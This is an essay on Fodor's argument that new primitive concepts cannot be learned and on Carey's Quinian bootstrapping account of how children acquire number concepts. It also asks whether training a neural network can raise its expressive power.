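# Layered features in neural networks and Carey's bootstrapping: can learning create new primitive concepts?

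## Fodor's argument that new primitive concepts cannot be learned

The problem of concept acquisition, in philosophy and cognitive science, is how a mind gets the concepts it thinks with. The usual answer is that it learns most of them, but from 1975 onwards the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this cannot be right. On Fodor's view, a learner can combine concepts it already has and find out which combinations fit the world, but it cannot learn a concept that cannot be built from them. Few people have accepted this conclusion, and those who reject it disagree about where the argument fails. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011) replies that children build systems of representation more powerful than the ones they began with, by a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping.

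Artificial neural networks raise the same question, and researchers can inspect their internal workings. A network that sorts photographs starts with random internal settings, and hardly any part of it responds to anything a person would have a name for. After training on many labelled pictures, it contains a unit that responds strongly to curved lines. Training may have enabled the network to represent something it could not represent before, or it may only have selected a curve detector that was already available to it.

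### What a network consists of

A neural network is a large number of simple units joined by connections, usually in layers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry gives the standard account of how one runs. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The input units take their activations from outside, for instance from the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Every other unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight (the strength) of the connection between them, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that gives zero unless the sum clears a threshold:

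$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of the receiving unit, the $a_i$ are the activations of the units that feed it, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, and $b_j$ is a constant that shifts the threshold. Training adjusts both the weights and $b_j$. If a weight is negative, activity in the sending unit suppresses the receiving one. All the units compute much the same function, so two networks with the same wiring can differ only in their weights.

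To train the network, a program runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the desired output (the error $E$), and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This is called gradient descent, and its update rule is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is the usual method for computing the slopes $\partial E/\partial w$. Training an interesting network typically takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Nobody specifies what the hidden units, those between input and output, respond to. When a hidden unit, or a direction in the activations of many units together, ends up responding to some describable property of the input, researchers call it a feature. The curve detector is a feature in this sense, whether or not it is also a concept.

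### Concepts, primitives and expressive power

Fodor uses "concept" to mean a mental representation that can be part of a thought. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, give the example of CHOCOLATE (capitals mark concepts, not words or things). Someone who has this concept can think about chocolate, want some, and plan to get it. HUGE PILE OF CHOCOLATE is also a concept, and it clearly has HUGE, PILE and CHOCOLATE as parts. Most of the debate is about lexical concepts, which match single words or the smallest meaningful parts of words.

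*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) defines a primitive concept as one that the mind does not build from, or define by, other concepts it has. Under this definition, a concept that is primitive in one person's mind could be built from other concepts in another's. A primitive concept may also have any amount of machinery underneath it, neural or otherwise, so long as that machinery does not consist of concepts.

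Unlike a primitive concept, a definable combination is a representation whose content is fixed by its parts and the way they combine. Language works this way, and on Fodor's theory so does thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* entry adds that a part must have a meaning of its own to count as a constituent. "John ran" is therefore a constituent of "John ran and Mary jumped", but "ran and Mary" is not. Fodor also holds that whenever the whole occurs in someone's mind, its constituents occur there too. Something can therefore cause a representation without being a constituent of it.

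Expressive power is the set of contents that a system can express with its primitives and its ways of combining them, if one ignores limits of memory and time. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate the idea with a model of how children learn words. The model starts with primitives such as CAUSE, GO and UP, and can form

$$\text{LIFT}(x,y) = \text{CAUSE}(x, \text{GO}(y, \text{UP}))$$

so that $x$ lifts $y$ when $x$ causes $y$ to go up. A learner who gives this its own symbol has a handy abbreviation, but the content was available from the start. The same goes for a programming language: nobody can write a program in Python that makes Python able to express something it could not express before. A real gain, in the terms that Amini (2023), in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, takes from Fodor, would be a predicate whose extension (the set of things it applies to) the earlier system had no means of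 expressing.

### Learning what a dax is

Fodor first distinguishes learning a concept from acquiring it in other ways. Someone might conceivably gain a new concept from a blow to the head or a brain operation, but that would not be learning, because the event gives no evidence about what the concept applies to. Similarly, in Rule and Piantadosi's example, a person who acquired SATURN on first seeing a swan would not have learned about Saturn from the swan. Learning requires a rational connection between the experience and the concept. The only process Fodor can find that provides this connection is hypothesis testing, in which the learner guesses what the concept applies to and checks the guess against cases.

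Psychologists' experiments on "concept learning" fit the description well. The experimenter makes up a word, "dax", shows the learner a series of cards, and says which of them are daxes. Suppose the cards are small or large and red or blue, and a dax is anything small or red. The learner has the concepts SMALL and RED, and can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. (LARGE is NOT SMALL, and BLUE is NOT RED.) There are four kinds of card, and each kind either is or isn't a dax, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. The learner's concepts can express all of them.

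| Card shown | Dax? | Rules still possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 16 | every rule from "all cards" to "no cards" |
| small red | yes | 8 | SMALL; RED; SMALL AND RED; SMALL OR RED |
| large red | yes | 4 | RED; LARGE OR RED; SMALL OR RED; all cards |
| small blue | yes | 2 | SMALL OR RED; all cards |
| large blue | no | 1 | SMALL OR RED |

After four cards the learner knows which rule is correct, but that rule was among the sixteen before the first card appeared. Statistical models of learning have the same property. In a Bayesian model the learner revises the probability of each hypothesis $h$ given data $d$ by the formula $P(h \mid d) = P(d \mid h)P(h)/P(d)$, so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the data. Fodor calls this process of revising beliefs about a fixed set of hypotheses belief fixation, and he puts 'concept learning' in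 quotation marks to indicate that other people mistake belief fixation for real concept learning.

Now suppose the experimenter defines a dax as a card with a striped border, but the learner lacks the concept STRIPED and has no concepts from which to build it. Eventually the learner sees two small red cards, one a dax and one not, and none of the sixteen rules fits both. More cards will not help, because the learner would have to consider the hypothesis that daxes are the cards with striped borders, which requires the concept STRIPED.

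Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, lays the reasoning out premise by premise, roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept C is to frame and confirm a hypothesis of the form "something is a C if and only if it is F".
2. Framing that hypothesis takes concepts that can express F.
3. If C is complex, concepts more basic than C can express F.
4. If C is primitive, only C itself can express F, so the learner must have C beforehand.
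5. Therefore nobody can learn a primitive concept.
6. Philosophers and linguists have failed to define lexical concepts in more basic terms, which suggests that most or all of them are primitive.
7. Therefore nobody learns most lexical concepts.

Premise 6 is an empirical conjecture, and Fodor's best-known support for it is the difficulty of defining the verb "paint". Laurence and Margolis retell his sequence of definitions and counterexamples. The first definition is "to cover with paint", but an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint without painting them. Adding an agent is not enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and soaks their own shoes has not painted their shoes. Requiring the agent to intend the covering also fails, because Michelangelo meant to cover the Sistine ceiling with paint, yet he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. If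 covering the surface must be the agent's primary intention, the definition counts Michelangelo as painting the tip of his brush each time he dips it. All these definitions also use the noun PAINT without defining it.

Fodor also doesn't think that a prototype, a summary of what typical members of a category are like, can replace a definition, because prototypes do not combine as concepts do. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish.

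This may not prove much. Laurence and Margolis themselves suspect that "Michelangelo paints his brush" may be odd rather than false. Definitions may also work better for infants' first concepts. At a symposium recorded in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the developmental psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that infants build these concepts from about sixteen innate primitives for space and motion. She defines a baby's ANIMAL as a thing that starts moving without contact, responds to other things from a distance, and moves rhythmically. If Mandler is right, premise 6 is doubtful, but the conclusion at step 5 is unaffected because the primitives are themselves innate.

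Other critics reject premise 1 because people learn many things without testing hypotheses. One bad meal, for example, can put a person off a food for good. Laurence and Margolis think this reply is weak, because nobody has explained how acquiring a concept could resemble acquiring a food aversion, and because Fodor doesn't need the premise. He can simply say that every concept is either constructed from primitives or innate. This restatement matters for neural networks because they do not obviously test hypotheses. Laurence and Margolis prefer to deny premise 4. They argue that someone can gain a primitive concept by entering the right causal relation with the thing it represents, without first stating what the concept means.

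### The versions of 1975, 1981 and 2008

Fodor gave the argument several times over more than thirty years, and its conclusion changed. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), which the University of Warwick lecture notes *Fodor and the paradox of learning* (2016) quote on this point, he concludes that learning a new language can never let people express more than they could already express in one they had before.

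Fodor also illustrates the argument with a child whose thought has only the resources of propositional logic, which joins whole sentences with AND, OR and NOT. To learn the quantifiers ALL and SOME, the child would need a hypothesis about when "all dogs bark" is true. It can think that Fido barks and Rex barks and so on down a list, but propositional logic has no way to express that the list is complete. Fodor accepts that the child might still gain the quantifiers if its brain matured or an injury rewired it, but he claims that this change would not be learning.

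The 1975 book is vague about complex concepts, which leaves room for some of them to be learned. Cain's *50,000 Innate Concepts* gives the example of a child who already has UNMARRIED and MAN and might learn BACHELOR by confirming that bachelors are unmarried men. By the time of "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy" (1981), Fodor thought this possibility made little difference, since so few words have definitions. He even suggested that a combination like SMALL OR RED might at first be available only to the part of the mind that frames hypotheses, and become available to memory and reasoning once the evidence had confirmed it. But if nearly all lexical concepts are primitive, little beyond obvious phrases can be learned this way. The result is radical concept nativism, the thesis that nearly all lexical concepts, including CARBURETOR, are unlearned. By Laurence and Margolis's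 reckoning, an adult with a vocabulary of 60,000 words would have at least that many innate concepts. Fodor did not expect to convince his readers and admitted that he was not convinced himself.

Even if nobody learns the concept CARBURETOR, experience plays some part in acquiring it, since people who never encounter a carburettor seldom think about one. Fodor proposed in 1981 that certain experiences trigger a concept that the organism's biology has already specified, much as the right stimulus releases an instinct. This proposal rests on a distinction that *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013) draws between rational-causal and brute-causal processes. In a rational-causal process, experience leads to a concept by providing evidence for it, whereas in a brute-causal process, experience activates the concept without supporting any hypothesis about it.

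Fodor saw a problem with triggering. If anything can be a trigger, it is unclear why people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, takes this as a sign that Fodor's two categories are incomplete and proposes a third, "intelligible-causal" processes. Japola-DesVergnes objects to a different step, accepting that an organism needs innate mechanisms for experience to trigger anything in it, but arguing that it does not follow that the concepts are innate too.

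By 2005 Fodor had decided that he had conceded too much. In the Cognitive Science Society transcript, he drops the premise that most concepts are primitive and argues that nobody can learn even BACHELOR. Confirming that bachelors are unmarried men requires thinking about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008) makes the same case with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and concludes that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". On this view, the learner in the dax experiment had SMALL OR RED as soon as it could frame the hypothesis, and it learned from the cards which concept goes with the word.

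Much here depends on what it takes to have a concept. Fodor complains that psychologists equate having a concept with being able to sort things correctly, when sorting is only one use of a concept that a person can already think with. Even if he is right, the new argument looks weaker to me than the old one.

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer this argument with the example of a dancer who misses a class and tries to learn an eight-move Scottish country dance by watching the others. Repeated viewing fills the gaps in the dancer's mental description of the sequence until only one move is missing. When the dancer sees what that move is, they have all the evidence but have not yet thought the complete description. The dancer acquires the complex concept at the end of the learning, so the learning cannot have presupposed it. This seems right for complex concepts, but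 the dancer could already represent every move in the sequence, so the example does not refute Fodor's 1975 conclusion about primitive concepts.

Fodor also later stopped inferring that unlearned concepts are innate. In the 2005 talk, he mentions imprinting, triggering and parameter setting as ways to acquire something without learning it. In the 2008 book, he sketches a two-stage process, which Rule and Piantadosi summarise. The learner first forms a stereotype, such as what doorknobs are typically like, and Fodor accepts that this is learning. The brain then moves from the stereotype to a concept that "locks" onto the property of being a doorknob. This second stage is purely neurological, perhaps something like a ball rolling into the nearest hollow. Fodor says very little about how it would work.

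Fodor can accept endless new combinations of concepts, triggered concepts, and concepts that arrive by brute causes, so a critic has to show more than that a child or a network acquires new representations. The 1975 version of his argument bears on whether bootstrapping gives children number concepts they could not previously express, and on whether training can raise a network's expressive power. The 1981 version concerns structure, and so bears on whether a curve detector gets its content from the edge detectors that feed it, as SMALL OR RED gets its content from SMALL and RED. Laurence and Margolis warn that networks have no automatic advantage here, because a theory that reduces concepts to "microfeatures" faces the same objections as one that reduces them to definitions. The 2008 version concerns whether gradient descent or bootstrapping is a rational response to evidence or is closer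 to a brute causal process, like the ball and the hollow.

### The argument applied to networks

Rule and Piantadosi extend the 1975 argument to deep neural networks, although they go on to argue that people gain expressive power in practice. The designer of a network chooses its architecture: how many units it has, how they connect, and what function each one runs. If the architecture has $n$ adjustable weights, each possible setting is a list $\theta$ of $n$ numbers, and each setting makes the network compute some function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs. The function class is the set of all of them:

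$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, f_\theta : \theta \in \mathbb{R}^n \,\}$$

Training moves the network from one setting to another in the same space, so the function the trained network computes belonged to $\mathcal{F}$ before training began.

A single unit can show this with the daxes. Suppose it has two inputs, $s$ (1 for a small card, 0 for a large one) and $r$ (1 for red, 0 for blue), and fires when $w_1 s + w_2 r + b > 0$. If the random starting values are $w_1 = 0.2$, $w_2 = -0.7$ and $b = 0.1$, the unit fires for blue cards but not for red ones. If the values change to $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, it fires for exactly the cards that are small or red. The unit is now a dax detector, but the setting that makes it one was already available before the change.

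The architecture also limits the unit to fourteen of the sixteen rules for sorting the cards. No values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ will make it fire for exactly the cards that are small or red but not both, or for exactly the remaining cards. An extra layer of units would make it possible to compute those two rules, but somebody would have to add the layer, because adjusting the existing weights cannot create one.

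The same reasoning applies to the photograph network. Some setting of its weights yields a curve detector, and gradient descent found such a setting. But the person in the dax experiment could think about small things and red things before seeing any cards, and used those concepts to frame the hypotheses. The untrained network has no working edge or curve detectors, only weights that could be adjusted to produce them.

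## How Quinian bootstrapping is supposed to produce number concepts

Carey agrees with Fodor about more than her conclusion suggests. She accepts that most lexical concepts are primitive, and that a learner who could only combine existing concepts would never gain expressive power. But she thinks that people and animals also learn in other ways, and that some of these produce new primitives. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, defends three theses about how this happens in childhood:

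1. Babies start with rich innate representations. As well as colours, shapes and sounds, they can represent objects, agents, goals, causes, and roughly how many things there are.
2. Development is discontinuous. Children later acquire systems of representation that can express contents the earlier systems could not.
3. Quinian bootstrapping, which takes its name from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is one learning process that gets children from the earlier systems to the later ones.

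Carey calls a representation innate if learning did not produce the mechanism that picks out the things the representation stands for. A baby can therefore have an innate ability to represent objects without being born with a symbol for any particular object.

Number is Carey's main example because she can say precisely what the early systems leave out. They let a baby represent a group as having about seven things, but not exactly seven.

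### Three systems without a seven

One of the early systems deals in approximate magnitudes. Infants, like rats, pigeons and monkeys, represent the size of a set by some quantity in the brain that grows with the number of items, such as the firing rate of a group of neurons. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts*, compares these quantities to lines, with a longer line for a bigger set. The noise grows along with the number. If someone estimates $n$ items many times, the standard deviation of the estimates is roughly

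$$\sigma_n = k\,n$$

for some constant $k$, so how easily they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them. This is Weber's law. Anyone can check it by trying to tap 28 times very fast while thinking "the" with each tap, which prevents counting. The attempts average about 28 but can range from 14 to 40, whereas attempts at four taps rarely miss by more than one.

Infants follow the same law. The psychologists Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed arrays of dots to babies about six months old until the babies lost interest, then changed the number of dots while controlling for area and density. The babies could tell 8 from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. *Core Systems of Number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) reports the same pattern with sequences of sounds.

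Even a more precise version of this system wouldn't represent the integers. Adults can often tell seven items from eight without counting, but the system has no symbol for exactly one, so it can't represent that eight is one more than seven. Because it compares numbers by ratio, the step from two to three seems the same size as the step from six to nine.

Another system, parallel individuation, keeps track of individual things. In experiments by Carey's laboratory, infants of 10 to 14 months watched objects go into a box that they could reach into but not see into. When three objects went in, the infants searched until they had found all three, but when four went in, they didn't search persistently for the rest, even if they had retrieved only one. Approximate magnitudes can't explain this failure, since four against one is a much easier ratio than three against two, which the same infants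 managed. Carey concludes that an infant holds one symbol in working memory for each object, with room for only three. A baby who sees three crackers has something like {cracker, cracker, cracker} in mind and can match these symbols one to one with the crackers it finds, but it has no symbol for the number three.

Language provides the remaining system. By age two, children understand some of the grammar of quantifiers such as "a", "some" and "all". "A" comes close to meaning "one", although it plays no part in arithmetic. Some languages also have a dual form for exactly two things, and a few have a trial form for three. But Carey and Barner (2019) report in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* that no language has a grammatical marker for five or any larger number, exact or approximate.

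None of these systems can express exactly seven. Carey says her account would be wrong if someone found another innate system with numerical content. She also admits nobody knows how much logic infants have, which leaves room for the objection that a child could build the integers from concepts it already has. The philosopher Georges Rey presses this objection, and *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) raises it in a different way, using a computer model.

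### One child learns to count

Shortly after her second birthday, a typical middle-class American child can recite the number words up to about ten and can point at toys in a row one by one, saying a word for each. According to Carey, "one, two, three, four" means no more to her at this stage than "a, b, c, d" would if she recited that while pointing. The list is a placeholder structure, meaning that the child knows its words only through their relations to one another, such as "six" coming after "five".

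*Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre and colleagues, 2006) describes three principles of counting. The counter must say the number words in a fixed order, give each thing exactly one word, and take the last word as the number of things (the cardinal principle). Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel proposed in 1978 that children grasp all three principles without words and use them to make sense of the count list. If so, two-year-olds who count toys correctly should soon be able to hand over five of them, but they can't.

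Psychologists test this with the give-a-number task. An experimenter asks the child to put a certain number of toys on a plate, and asks for one more after each success and one fewer after each failure. A child who gives two correctly at least two times out of three, and doesn't also give two when asked for other numbers, but who fails at three, is a "two"-knower. Children pass through the stages in the same order:

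| Stage | Rough age | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for three | Asked for four | Asked for six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the list only | just after 2 | any amount | any amount | any amount | any amount | any amount |
| "One"-knower | 2 to 2½ | 1 | a handful | a handful | a handful | a handful |
| "Two"-knower | six to nine months later | 1 | 2 | a handful | a handful | a handful |
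| "Three"-knower | some months later | 1 | 2 | 3 | a handful | a handful |
| "Four"-knower (not every child) | soon after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | a handful |
| Cardinal-principle knower | 3½ to 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The ages are approximate. Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021, *Starting small*) recruited children from preschools and museums. In their sample, the "one"-knowers averaged 3.1 years old and the cardinal-principle knowers averaged 3.6.

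Carey thinks the child builds the meanings of the first few number words from parallel individuation. In 2007 she and Mathieu Le Corre proposed that the child stores a model of a one-member set, $\{i\}$, in long-term memory, and another of a two-member set, $\{j, k\}$. The child then applies "two" to any set whose members can be matched one to one with $j$ and $k$. Infants already make short-lived models and match them to things, so the only new step is to store a model long-term and attach a word to it.

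Grammatical number marking also seems to help children learn number words. Children learning Chinese or Japanese, which don't mark nouns as singular or plural, become "one"-knowers several months later than children learning English. Slovenian allows a closer comparison because some of its dialects have a dual form and others don't. Carey and Barner report that children who speak a dual dialect learn "one" and "two" sooner, although both groups get about the same amount of counting practice.

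The child now has a memorised list and, separately, meanings for three or four of the words on it. The words themselves connect the two. When she counts three spoons she finishes on "three", which is what she would have called the spoons without counting. The same thing happens with one spoon and with two. This coincidence prompts her to line up the order of the words with the order of the sets:

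| Count list | "one" | "two" | "three" | "four" | "five" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored set | $\{i\}$ | $\{i, j\}$ | $\{i, j, k\}$ | $\{i, j, k, l\}$ | none |

Moving one word along the top row goes with adding one individual in the bottom row. The child then guesses that the pattern holds for the rest of the list, including the words for which she has no stored set. If $w$ is a number word and $\text{next}(w)$ is the word after it, then

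$$w \text{ refers to sets of } n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{next}(w) \text{ refers to sets of } n+1$$

After this inductive leap, "five" means one more than four, "six" means one more than five, and "seven" picks out sets of exactly seven. The child has guessed a general rule from three or four cases, and Carey agrees that the guess has no logical warrant. She argues that SEVEN is nevertheless a new primitive, because the child doesn't define it by combining older concepts. The concept gets its content partly from the place of "seven" in the count list and from the procedure of counting. Some of the process also involves no hypothesis testing, since a child can memorise a list of words the way she would a telephone number.

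Even if all this is right, the child doesn't yet understand the integers. Her list stops at ten or so, and she has learned something closer to a rule about counting, that if somebody adds one thing to a set, the count will end on the next word. About six months later she connects the words above "five" with approximate magnitudes, and can estimate that a cloud of dots contains about eight. After that she works out that there is no highest number. She doesn't understand division well enough to treat whole numbers as a subset of the fractions until late primary school or high school.

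### Easy routes and a hard one

Children take a year and a half or more to get from reciting the list to using it. Carey argues that other new primitives are easy to acquire, and her clearest example is a small North American bird, the indigo bunting. Buntings migrate at night and steer by the stars. They can't be born knowing which stars mark north, because those stars change as the Earth's axis shifts over tens of thousands of years. A nestling learns them by watching the sky turn, finding the point it turns around, and storing the pattern of stars near that point. Later it can find north from a single glance at the sky. The biologist Stephen Emlen showed this by raising nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around an arbitrary point. When the time came to migrate, the birds treated that point as north.

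The bunting has a mechanism that computes one kind of result from one kind of input. It doesn't compare rival hypotheses about where north is, or build its representation by combining others with AND and OR. A bird that never sees the night sky as a nestling cannot later learn where north is, however long it watches the stars.

Carey grants that the bunting's star map is more like perception than thought, so she also gives a conceptual example, a person seeing a kangaroo for the first time. People notice when an object has a complex but regular shape, has parts that look useful, or plainly belongs to a broader kind they know, such as animals. These cues lead the person to form a new concept that means roughly "the same kind of thing as that". The person assumes that all kangaroos share something hidden that makes them kangaroos. Everything else about the concept is open to revision, including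 the pouch, the hopping, and whether there is a new kind at all, since the animal might turn out to be a mutant raccoon. No list of features defines KANGAROO, and the person couldn't think about kangaroos before the encounter. Carey counts this new ability as a gain in expressive power.

In both cases the learner already has a role for the new representation. The bunting has a navigation system that needs a representation of north, and people already reason about kinds of animals. But a two-year-old has no existing role for the concept SEVEN. She first has to learn to count, and counting then gives the number concepts their role. Carey thinks this is why bootstrapping is hard and why many people never go through it.

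The easy cases probably won't persuade Fodor, whose 2008 account already allows for concepts that are acquired this way without being learned. Carey's test for learning is more generous. A change counts as learning if a scientist can see that the input provided relevant evidence for it, whether or not the learner weighs that evidence. By that test, the nestling has learned where north is. It's less clear that seeing a kangaroo once provides the rational connection Fodor asks for. Bootstrapping more plausibly provides one, since the child's guess about "five" is at least a reasonable response to what she knows about "one" to "four".

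### Evidence from children, adults and a parrot

There is strong evidence that children go through these stages. Children who are "two"-knowers on the give-a-number task are also "two"-knowers when they label pictures or estimate quantities. Carey reports that when an experimenter asks for four toys, gets the wrong number, and tells the child to count and fix it, cardinal-principle knowers add or remove toys as needed. Younger children almost always add more, even if they have just counted six. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, tested 73 children aged two to four and found that those in the earlier stages were already good at the mechanics of counting, so clumsiness can't be what holds them back.

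Approximate magnitudes don't seem to supply the missing meanings. Carey and Barner describe an experiment in which 60 children who had recently become cardinal-principle knowers learned to say which of two pictures showed "ten" animals. They all learned the training pairs, but with new animals in new arrangements they chose correctly 40% of the time for ten against seven, 52% for ten against twenty and 50% for ten against thirty. Guessing would give 50%. The children could easily see that thirty animals are more than ten, but they hadn't connected "ten" with how ten things look. They had only one training session, so such connections might still form slowly in ordinary life, but other studies also find that most children lack them for numbers above three or four until after they can use counting.

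If exact large numbers depend on a count list, adults without one should lack them. Carey cites studies of the Pirahã by Peter Gordon and by Michael Frank and colleagues. The Pirahã are an Amazonian people whose language has words for roughly "one", "two" and "many", and they distinguished small sets exactly but large sets only approximately. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found the same in deaf adults who had grown up among people who count but had learned neither a spoken nor a signed language. These results fit Carey's account, but they don't show how a count list produces number concepts. People can also get exact numbers without reciting words, and many societies have tallied things against fingers, toes and other body parts. In some dialects of Hup, another Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand" and the word for twenty as "feet-be-finish".

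The most surprising evidence comes from Alex, a grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg had trained for 27 years. Alex could already label sets of one to six things in English, name the Arabic digits 1 to 6, and say which of two digits was bigger, although nobody had taught him the order of the digits or paired them with sets. Pepperberg and Carey (2012), in *Grey Parrot Number Acquisition*, tested whether he could work out what "seven" and "eight" meant from their order alone.

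The experimenters first taught him to name the digits 7 and 8, which took over a year because he found the sounds difficult ("seven" came out as "sih-none"). Then they taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Without further training, he correctly ordered the new digits relative to 1 to 5 on 17 of 20 trials. He had not yet heard "seven" or "eight" applied to a set of things. When the experimenters put seven or eight objects on a tray and asked how many there were, his first answer was right on 22 of 30 trials, compared with about 10 expected from guessing among "six", "seven" and "eight". When they mixed sets of different colours and asked "What color seven?" or "What color eight?", he was right on all 12 trials, although half of them included a set of nine or ten. A second person who couldn't see what was on the tray judged his answers.

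The order Alex had learned was compatible with "seven" meaning ten and "eight" meaning twenty, but he guessed, without being corrected, that each number was one more than the last. Carey had thought bootstrapping was unique to humans, but this result changed her mind. She also cites an experiment in which Margaret Livingstone and colleagues trained four young macaques to choose the larger of two arrays of dots and, on other days, the later of two symbols in a 21-item list. When the monkeys first had to choose between dots and a symbol, they picked whichever stood for the bigger reward. This resembles how a child aligns two orderings, though the monkeys didn't have to guess the meaning of a new symbol.

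Alex's success doesn't show that he learned as children do. He never recited a count list, he learned "three" and "four" before "one", and his trainers had always introduced numbers in pairs, with each number differing by one from either its partner or a number he already knew. Pepperberg and Carey also can't rule out that he relied on very precise approximate magnitudes. If he could see the difference between six, seven and eight things, he might simply have given the next label to the next size up that he could distinguish. They think this is unlikely because Alex did especially well when they added or removed one or two objects while he watched, which suggests that he was thinking in steps of one.

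### Whether children who can count make the leap

A child might be able to hand over six toys on request without understanding why counting works, so Sarnecka and Carey devised a more direct test of that understanding, the Unit Task. The experimenter puts four things in a box, tells the child there are four, adds one, and asks whether there are now five or six. Cardinal-principle knowers did better than younger children, as Carey's account predicts. But Schneider and colleagues point out that the cardinal-principle knowers were right only 67% of the time when the box started with four or five things, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

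Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 cardinal-principle knowers. Many didn't know which of two numbers in their own count list was greater, or that each number is one more than the last. Some who succeeded with four and five failed with thirteen, though they could count well past it. A child who had made Carey's inductive leap should know that the "one more" rule applies to the whole list. Later studies by David Barner's group found that children don't apply it to every number until they are about six and very good at counting.

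Schneider and colleagues suspected that the early successes had nothing to do with the count list. A child who hears that there are four fish in a bowl could picture four fish, add another, and recognise the result as a set that people call "five". If so, children should pass the test for small familiar numbers before they understand counting. The experimenters hid between one and five plastic fish in a bowl, added one, and asked 76 children how many there were. Even children who hadn't reached the cardinal-principle stage could answer correctly for number words they knew, and the older children also succeeded only with very small numbers. The older children may have failed with larger numbers because keeping track of the fish while searching a half-learned list overloaded their memory. Training in the count list improves the scores of cardinal-principle knowers, but not those of younger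 children.

Carey and Barner accept much of this. They suggest that a new cardinal-principle knower may be following a "blind procedure", putting the right number of toys on the plate without understanding why the procedure works. On their view, she learns from repeated counting, by about five and a half, that every number has a successor. Learning the grammar of longer number words may help, since anyone who knows how to get from "twenty-one" to "twenty-two" has a rule for continuing the list. Barner (2017), in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, departs further from the original account by arguing that children learn small and large numbers by different mechanisms and that the logic of counting comes from the procedure itself.

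Children also take time to learn that equal sets must have the same number. In one experiment, they shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients, counted one share, and then had to say how many sweets another recipient had. Four-year-olds failed and most five-year-olds succeeded. More recently, Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, found that children who could count large sets often but not always gave equal sets the same number word.

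These findings do not undermine Carey's second thesis, because by six, children can express exact numbers that none of the three starting systems can express. The findings count more against the idea that a child gains this ability in a single step at three and a half. If a new cardinal-principle knower is only following a procedure, she can produce seven toys without yet having the concept SEVEN, and she must acquire that concept over the next two years. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, raises a different worry, which is that if psychologists say a child has number concepts only once she has mastered verbal counting, their criterion guarantees that number concepts are learned, because nobody is born knowing number words. Carey therefore needs independent evidence that younger children lack the concepts, and her best evidence comes from the failures of adults without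 count lists.

The count list still seems to play much of the role Carey gave it. Maheshwari and Barner (2026) conclude in *One, Two, Three, Four… What's More?* that children use the relation between each number and the next, rather than a connection with approximate magnitudes, to learn that later words in the list stand for greater quantities.

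## Whether bootstrapping adds primitives or recombines old ones

A six-year-old can think about exactly seven spoons, but a two-year-old apparently can't. Someone who sides with Fodor can accept this and still deny that the older child has a new primitive. Carey has to rule out two possibilities: that the child had the concept SEVEN from birth and counting only made it usable, and that she built it from concepts she already had at two.

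### Possessed and manifest concepts

In *Innate and Learned* (2014), the philosopher Georges Rey argues that bootstrapping can make a concept usable but can't add to what a mind is able to express. He distinguishes manifest concepts, which a mind can use now in thinking and acting, from possessed concepts, which it has the potential to use. Experiments on children show which concepts are manifest at a given age, but Rey holds that they have no bearing on expressive power, which he considers a matter of logic and meaning. He accepts that a child who learns to count gains what he calls functioning psychological expressive power, which he thinks is Carey's real concern. But he argues that the child's semantic expressive power, which is Fodor's concern, stays the same. Rey calls his view ecumenical because it allows concepts to be both innate and learned.

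Carey replies that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Anyone who comes to use a concept must have had the potential to use it, so even someone who rejects innate ideas would have to agree that babies possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY. Similarly, an indigo bunting nestling in Emlen's planetarium could have learned to treat any of a huge number of star patterns as north, so in this sense it possesses a huge number of representations of north, although nothing in its brain describes any of them. Carey thinks Rey slides from this notion to a much stronger one, in which possessed concepts already exist as alternatives for the learner to choose among or build from. The stronger notion would need evidence. A learner who tests hypotheses can only use representations that are manifest at the time.

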